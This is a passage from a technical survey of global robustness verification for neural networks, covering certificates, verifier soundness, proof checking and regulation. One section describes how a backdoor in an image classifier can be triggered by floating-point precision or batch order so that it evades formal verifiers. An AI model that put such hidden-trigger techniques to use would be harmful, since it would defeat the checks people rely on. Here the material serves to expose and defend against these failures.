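With ε = 0.1 under l-infinity, the example network satisfies this condition for δ = 0.2. Each score changes by 0.08 between the two test inputs, so the pair meets the condition even though the predicted class changes. As with standard robustness, an input is guaranteed to keep its class only if its margin is above 2δ, which is 0.4 here.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a network as globally robust if every input that it assigns to a class with a margin of at least δ keeps that class when perturbed. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest such δ. In the example, a change of 0.1 can reach the line x2 = 0 only from inputs with a margin of at most 0.2, so every input with a larger margin is safe. The guarantee does not cover the test input, which has a margin of 0.08. A low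 threshold is therefore useful only if most real inputs have margins above it.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the network answer ⊥, meaning "not robust here". Any two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class unless at least one gets ⊥. If the example network answers ⊥ wherever x2 is between −0.05 and 0.05, the remaining A and B inputs are more than 0.1 apart and the property holds. Both test inputs get ⊥. A network that always answers ⊥ also satisfies the definition, so engineers must also measure how often the network gives a correct class.

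### Counting inputs by probability

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, consider only inputs that a generative model produces. For each class c, a generator G_c turns random noise z into an image of that class, and the classifier C must satisfy

P( C(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z ) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the generator for class A returns (1, 0.5 + 0.2z), where z follows a standard normal distribution. If z may change by 0.5, x2 changes by up to 0.1. The test input, which corresponds to z = −2.3, still fails, as does every input with z ≤ −2. These inputs have a total probability of about 2.3 per cent, so the network passes if δ is at least 2.3 per cent.

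The result depends on the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, and 4 of the digits were unrecognisable or misidentified, so a classifier cannot be expected to get them all right. A small network scored 99.8 per cent on ordinary test images but 92.8 per cent on digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. Neither score includes any change to z. A full robustness check would have needed tens of thousands of local proofs, which was impractical in 2019, so they only searched for failures and found some within a minute. Kaulen's 2026 benchmark involved 60,000 local checks, so the number of checks alone is no longer prohibitive, although putting a generator in front of the classifier makes each check harder.

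Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the share of inputs from a distribution that are not locally robust. If all inputs in the example region are equally likely, 10 per cent of them are not locally robust at ε = 0.1, including the test input. They also allow each input a local failure probability of up to t under random perturbations and plot the share of inputs that stay within this limit. For the example network with uniform noise, this share is 90 per cent at t = 0, 95 per cent at t = 0.25 and 100 per cent at t = 0.5.

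Estimating the share to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 18,400 random inputs by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. This assumes every local result is correct. To save time, Li and colleagues partly rely on the assumption that the margins around each input are roughly normally distributed. The guarantee is weaker where they are not.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply a Lipschitz condition to random pairs:

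P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − ρ

Here both x and x′ come from the distribution of real inputs. With k = 2 and l-infinity distances, every pair in the example passes, including the two test inputs. With k = 1.9, about one close pair in ten near the boundary fails. Like the limit on score changes, this property allows the class to change. Two independently taken photographs are almost never within a small ε of each other, so for images the property applies to very few pairs, and it does not cover a photograph and its noisy copy. Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm for checking the property but reported no experiments.

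### Lipschitz certificates

Dividing an input's margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a guaranteed radius, as shown earlier for (1, 0.5). If the constant K holds everywhere, so that

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

then this one number certifies a radius of at least m(x)/K for every input, including new ones, because the margin cannot reach zero any closer. Engineers calculate K once, and each new input then needs only one run of the network and a division. With more than two classes, they do this for each rival class and take the smallest radius.

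The usual upper bound on K is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Under l-infinity, the first layer of the example network can turn a change of ε in both inputs into a change of 2ε in x1 − x2 or x1 + x2, so its norm is 2. ReLU never stretches a distance. Subtracting h1 from h2 can double the change again, so the product is 4. At (1, 0.5), where the margin is 1, this certifies a radius of 0.25. The true constant is 2, which gives the critical radius of 0.5. The product is too large because the output could change by 4ε only if h1 and h2 both changed by 2ε, and an input change that moves x1 − x2 by 2ε leaves x1 + x2 unchanged.

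How tight the bound is depends on the choice of distance. Under l2, both norms are √2, so their product equals the true constant, 2. Leino and colleagues use l2 and report that the corresponding bound for l-infinity is loose.

Their design, the GloRo Net, adds a score for ⊥. If j is the leading class and K_ij limits how fast its lead over class i can change, the extra score is

f_⊥(x) = the highest value of f_i(x) + K_ij·ε over all i ≠ j

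A class can beat ⊥ only if its certified radius is above ε. Certifying each input up to ε/2 is enough to keep different classes at least ε apart. If two inputs within ε of each other both get a class, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so both classes must equal the class the network predicts at the midpoint. For the test input with ε = 0.1, the score for ⊥ is 0.96 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.06, which beats A's 1.04.

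Training treats ⊥ as a wrong answer for every image, which discourages steepness anywhere in the network. Leino and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, with an l2 radius of 36/255. They compared it with two other certified training methods, KW and BCP, and with randomized smoothing:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds to certify the test set |
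|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 77.0 | 58.4 | 0.4 |
| BCP | 65.7 | 51.3 | 5.8 |
| KW | 60.1 | 50.9 | 2,515.6 |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1 | 64.2 | 36,845.5 |

Smoothing certifies more images but takes more than ten hours, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certified radius is so small that, if all 3,072 values in an image change equally, the certificate covers a change of only two-thirds of a brightness step in each.

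BCP calculates a separate Lipschitz constant around each input, and this local constant is never larger than the global one. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs, some other network has a global constant that certifies the same inputs with the same classes. The theorem does not ensure that training will find this network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the calculated upper bound on the global constant was 15.8, while the steepest change a search found was 11.0. If the true constant were 11.0, using it would raise certified accuracy to about 64 per cent.

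Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that nobody can directly compute the share of a distribution that a network classifies correctly and robustly. On the test set, this share lies between the GloRo Net's certified accuracy of 58.4 per cent and its accuracy of 69.2 per cent under PGD. Allowing for sampling error over 10,000 test images, the share for new images from the same distribution is between about 57 and 71 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

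These certificates are valid only if K is a true upper limit. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, warn that programs often estimate the norms by power iteration, which does not guarantee an upper limit. The method repeatedly applies a layer to a vector and measures how much the layer stretches it, so stopping early can give too low a value. If it returned 1.8 instead of 2 for the example network, the certificate at (1, 0.5) would extend to a distance of 0.56, although the class can change at 0.5. Tobler and colleagues found existing certifiers that an attacker could exploit, and wrote a replacement whose code they formally verified.

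### Two copies of the network

Most global definitions concern pairs of inputs, so one run of the network cannot reveal a violation. The standard solution is to give a verifier two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and require the two inputs to be close. Boetius and Leue add a small network before the copies to generate the pairs and another after them to check the outputs, so that existing verifiers can handle the whole as a single network.

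The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the number of possible combinations of active and inactive units. The larger input region also means that fewer units stay in one state. In the ball of radius 0.45 around (1, 0.5), only one ReLU of the example network is unstable. Over the whole region, both are unstable in both copies, which raises the number of combinations from 2 to at most 16. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

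Treating the copies separately also gives loose bounds. Over the example region, x1 + x2 runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 2.5 in each copy and could seem to differ by 2.5 between them. If the verifier tracks the difference between the copies instead, x1 + x2 differs by at most 0.2 when ε is 0.1. ReLU cannot increase a difference, so h2 also differs by at most 0.2. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) links corresponding units in this way throughout the two copies.

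### Complexity

In theory, the second copy does not make the problem fundamentally harder. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that checking local robustness of ReLU networks under l-infinity is in co-NP, so every violation has a short proof that is easy to check. The proof lists which ReLUs are active and which output condition fails, and a linear program then checks whether a matching input exists within the allowed distance. The same argument works for limits on score changes between two inputs, with a list of active ReLUs for each copy. The argument does not work for l2, because that distance is not linear.

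The global property is also as hard as any problem in co-NP. The earlier 3-SAT network had an output y1 that reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and an output y2 that measures how far the inputs are from 0 or 1. For a formula with k clauses, replace them with the single output ReLU(y1 − k·y2):

- **If the formula has a solution,** the output is 1 there, and 0 when all inputs are 0.5.
- **If it has no solution,** the output is 0 everywhere, because moving away from 0 and 1 raises y1 by at most k·y2.

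With inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the output therefore changes by at most 0.5 exactly when the formula has no solution. The network's Lipschitz constant over these inputs is zero in that case and positive otherwise, so calculating exact Lipschitz constants is hard too.

### What global verifiers can decide

VHAGaR encodes both copies as a mixed-integer program. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested it on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. On the largest, which classifies handwritten digits, VHAGaR took 4.9 minutes on average to find the safe margin for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The safe margin was 25 per cent of the highest margin any input could reach. Images in the dataset reached up to 42 per cent of that maximum, so the guarantee covers some real digits. Marabou had found no useful limits after three hours.

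For shifts of one to three pixels, however, the safe margin was 99 per cent of the maximum, far above anything in the dataset, so the guarantee covers practically no real digits. The property includes every possible arrangement of pixels, so a few meaningless images with high margins are enough to raise the threshold.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which computes a bound on how much one chosen output score can differ between two close inputs. SABRE first runs an older tool, RaVeN, which tracks the differences between two copies of the network, one for each input. If that fails, SABRE splits the problem according to which copy has the larger input at a chosen ReLU. This tightens the bounds but does not make the method complete.

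| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 of 817 problems, or 39 per cent. Splitting on differences was much better than splitting on single ReLUs for ACAS Xu, where the alternatives added only 9 and 12 solutions, but worse for CIFAR-10, where they added 31 and 28. On ACAS Xu, pairs of inputs seemed much harder to verify than single inputs. Three tools in the 2026 competition decided every single-input query, while RaVeN and SABRE solved fewer than half of the global ones in up to 420 seconds each, though the properties also differed.

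For ACAS Xu, the input regions come from the system's operating conditions. In the image problems, each region is a small box around one picture, in which a pixel can change by at most 12/256, so a proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it.

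## From a proof about a model to a claim about a deployed system

A verifier's proof that a network is robust supports the same claim about the deployed system only if the deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed, the proof is correct, and the proven property covers the input changes that the system will encounter in use. For each of these conditions, researchers have found cases where it does not hold.

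### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 10⁸ it can represent only every eighth whole number, so a computer rounds 10⁸ + 1 back to 10⁸, and

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1. The result depends on the order of the operations.

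Rounding can make the example network violate a property that was proved for it in real arithmetic. We can replace the unit h2 with ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10⁸) and subtract 10⁸ again when computing the score of class A. In real arithmetic, the two constants cancel everywhere in the ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 0.5), so the network still chooses A there and the earlier proof still holds. In single precision, 10⁸ + 1.5 rounds to 10⁸, so the score of A becomes 0. The score of B stays at 0.5, and the network outputs B even for the unperturbed input.

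An engineer would notice an error this blatant in the first test on the real hardware, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker can hide one. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for everything the deployed network can output. They added a small detector to a classifier of handwritten digits. The detector computes ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision (32 bits) and 1 in double precision (64 bits). This difference switches on a backdoor that changes the classifier's answer. One of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. A team that tested and verified this network only in 64 bits would have no warning that it would fail when deployed in 32.

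Other detectors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. This order depends on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed together. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network scored 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight detected the easiest order-based backdoor but missed the hardest one and the backdoor triggered by precision. The hardest order-based backdoor did not switch on in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the precision backdoor.

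Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse the real-number network. Interval bounds hold for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding, but on many systems that order varies from run to run.

These networks were sabotaged, so the attack matters most when an engineer gets the weights from somebody else. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also measured the effect on ordinary networks. A Lipschitz certificate requires the margin m(x) to exceed K·ε. The calculated Lipschitz constant K is usually too large, which might give the certificates enough slack to absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a formally verified certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions.

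Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found none at the networks' standard l2 radii, from 0.141 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009, which is small but not negligible.

Murray then altered the digit classifier much as we altered the example network, adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates (2.5 per cent of certified images) for a network trained on pictures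 of clothes and 370 (7.9 per cent) for one trained on CIFAR-10. All three counts are lower bounds.

A larger K cannot solve the problem, since rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead adds an allowance r for rounding:

m(x) > K·ε + r

Here r is an upper bound on the combined effect of rounding on the margin at x and at any other input in the ball. For the example network at (1, 0.5), m is 1 and K·ε is 0.8 when ε is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for r. An r below 0.000001 is enough to cover single-precision rounding in the original network. In the version with 10⁸, rounding changes the margin at (1, 0.5) by 1.5, so r must be at least 1.5 and the input gets no certificate.

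The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it still takes only milliseconds per input. The allowance eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those lost. The method covers fully connected networks with activation functions that cause no rounding themselves, such as ReLU.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example of what this can catch in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Mathematically, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x grows, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at 15.000003. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to networks with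 up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong ones on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. The tools have improved since earlier versions of this benchmark, but they are far from replacing dedicated network verifiers.

### Errors in the verifier

The certifier that Murray refuted had replaced a faulty one. Tobler and colleagues had found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published with their GloRo Nets.

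One flaw affected networks with very small weights. If we halve all the weights in one layer and double those in the next, a ReLU network without bias terms computes the same function, and the product of the layers' norms stays the same. In the example network, the l-infinity norms change from 2 and 2 to 1 and 4. After enough repetitions, however, the published program calculated a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly rescaled a digit classifier that had not been trained for robustness. The program reported that 98.42 per cent of test images were both correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

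A second flaw made the program issue a certificate at any radius when all output scores were equal. It should issue none for a tie, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces a tie. The third flaw was a rounding error that could turn a very small Lipschitz constant into zero.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification. The proof rules out all three flaws. But the specification describes a network that computes with real numbers, so Murray could still find false certificates.

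Full verifiers are usually too large and too heavily optimised for this kind of treatment, so developers mostly test them. Testing them on hard queries is difficult because nobody knows the right answers. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for a whole benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 unchecked proofs in 2026 were for the same benchmark.

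Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this problem by training networks with counterexamples they had planted. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, but to classify correctly every other point that an attack could find. The misclassified regions are tiny. In one network with ε = 0.5, a correctly classified point lay on average only 0.00026 from the planted counterexample.

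They kept only counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. Some of the other queries have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested "proved" some of the false properties:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** each accepted all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of the image by their averages. Both use the library auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the error.
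- **The 2023 version of Marabou** accepted 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an outside solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou accepted none, although neither could process the transformers. Agreement between two verifiers that share a library is therefore weak evidence. A good result on SoundnessBench also applies only to the layer types it includes.

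The verification competition also uses a version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in 2025 had a counterexample, so any "proved" result probably indicated a bug.

Across the 2026 regular track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an unfinished prototype, had 955, and five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. These figures are hard to turn into an error rate because they include violations reported without a valid counterexample, which are less dangerous than false proofs. False proofs are also normally counted only if some tool finds a counterexample to them.

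Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the specification slightly, which could make a true property look false. Since 2026 the input must meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime recomputes the network's output. If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes any proof by another tool. If it violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute other tools' proofs.

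At ε = 0.49999, for example, the example network's lowest margin around (1, 0.5) is 0.00002, so the property is true. A tool would get full points for proving the property, but also for returning the input (1, 0.00001) as a counterexample. The rule is sensible for a competition, but the outputs come from one reference program on one kind of machine, and a deployed system may round differently.

### Proofs that another program can check

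Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a counterexample is easy to check, but a "proved" verdict usually comes with no evidence. The remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

The earlier proof at ε = 0.45, which split the ball on the sign of x1 − x2, shows why checking is easier than searching. To make it checkable, the verifier assumes that m ≤ 0 somewhere in the ball and records a contradiction for each part:

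- **Where x1 ≥ x2,** a failure requires 2·x2 ≤ 0. The ball requires x2 ≥ 0.05, and doubling this gives 2·x2 ≥ 0.1. Together they give 0.1 ≤ 0.
- **Where x1 < x2,** a failure requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The ball requires x1 ≥ 0.55 and x2 ≥ 0.05, and adding these gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6. Together they give 0.6 ≤ 0.

The verifier had to find a useful split and the right multiples of each constraint, while the checker only has to confirm that the two parts cover the ball, then multiply and add. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) uses the same approach on a larger scale, with a tree of cases and a contradiction of this kind at the end of every branch. The checker needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding. If a check fails, the user gets a warning, but the property may still be true because the error may be only in the written proof.

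These proofs can be enormous, because they may contain many intermediate results that the verifier stored for possible later use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37 to 82 per cent by removing the results that the final proof does not use. Some proofs probably cannot be made short, because if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

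Proof-writing verifiers have also lacked some of the shortcuts that make verification fast, such as abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose writing two proofs, one that the simpler network has the property and one that its possible outputs include all of the original's. They describe this work as preliminary.

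*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that when a verifier produces a proof, we have to trust the proof checker instead of the verifier, which helps because the checker is small enough to be verified. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and raises some of the same doubts about rounding and coding errors as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover.

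The proof also has to be about the network that actually runs. Engineers usually export a trained network to a separate file for the verifier, and a mistake in the export would mean that a correct proof describes a different network. *TorchLean* (2026) avoids this step by using the same graph of operations to run the network and to state the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An outside solver can still do the hard search for bounds, and Lean then checks the bounds it finds.

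Checking cannot repair a theorem that makes the wrong assumptions, as Murray's false certificates show.

### What standards and the law ask for

Standards partly address the last premise, that the property matches the use. *ISO/IEC 24029-2* (ISO/IEC, 2023), which covers formal proofs, requires developers to specify the network's domain, the set of inputs it is intended for, using clearly defined attributes. For a system that captures faces, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70 per cent of the face being visible. The training data should represent the data expected in use.

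To prove that a network is robust to noisy inputs, developers must state a stability property, the extent to which the output stays the same as the inputs vary over a domain. They can phrase it as a yes-or-no question about a threshold or look for the largest stable domain, which for an epsilon-ball is given by the critical radius. The standard also covers robustness during design, validation, deployment and operation. It is a methodology, so developers choose the perturbations and their sizes.

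Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

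These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general aims without metrics or thresholds. The article mentions adversarial examples but does not specify how large a change a system must withstand. The Act leaves such details to European standards. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks. A further part of the ISO/IEC series, with tests and metrics, was still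 in preparation. They fear that providers will have to interpret the law themselves and will make arbitrary choices.

Robustness thresholds should vary with the data and the application. Perturbations small enough to leave most handwritten digits readable can make the object in some CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable, so no single limit ε would suit both. The kind of error that matters also varies. A filter that selects safe videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it blocks some good ones. A shop that looks for thieves may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. Protection against adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may be unimportant for a model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

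If everything is left to the provider, it can pick the perturbation that its network handles best. For example, a report on the Airbus runway classifier that covered only brightness would have been correct but would have hidden the classifier's weakness to noise. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, and separate standards for each field that identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A shared collection of tests and benchmarks would keep both kinds of standards up to date. This would take much of the choice away from the provider while still letting the tests depend on how the network is used, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

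### Writing out a complete claim

Owotogbe and colleagues describe a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated behaviour under stated conditions, as judged by a stated acceptance criterion. The criterion, such as a minimum accuracy, should be fixed before the test. Otherwise, a provider could adopt whatever figure the network reached.

They drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from the literature and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on external components and suppliers. It belongs there because a new software library or a different number of images per batch was enough to trigger the backdoors of Szász and colleagues.

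One of the certified networks in the 2026 competition is described in enough detail to write out a full claim. The network served only as a benchmark, so it has no acceptance criterion. A buyer might have required, for example, that at least 60 per cent of test images be both classified correctly and proved robust.

- **Network:** the standard-width CNN-7 for CIFAR-10, trained with MTL-IBP for ε = 2/255 and treated as a function of real numbers.
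- **Property:** classification robustness, so the correct class has the highest score throughout the perturbation set.
- **Perturbation set:** all images within an l-infinity distance of 2/255 of the original image.
- **Data:** the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set.
- **Method:** one run of α,β-CROWN per image in its standard configuration, with a limit of 1,000 seconds and no separate check of the proofs.
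- **Result:** the property was proved for 6,604 images, or 66.04 per cent. The network classified 83.54 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Another 658 images timed out and count as not proved. For new images from the same source, the same procedure would succeed on between 65 and 67 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.
- **Exclusions:** images from other sources; larger changes; blur, fog, rotation and other changes that leave the ball; rounding and the order of operations on the deployed hardware; errors in the verifier; faults in the camera or in the software that acts on the network's answer; and altered images that people would label differently.
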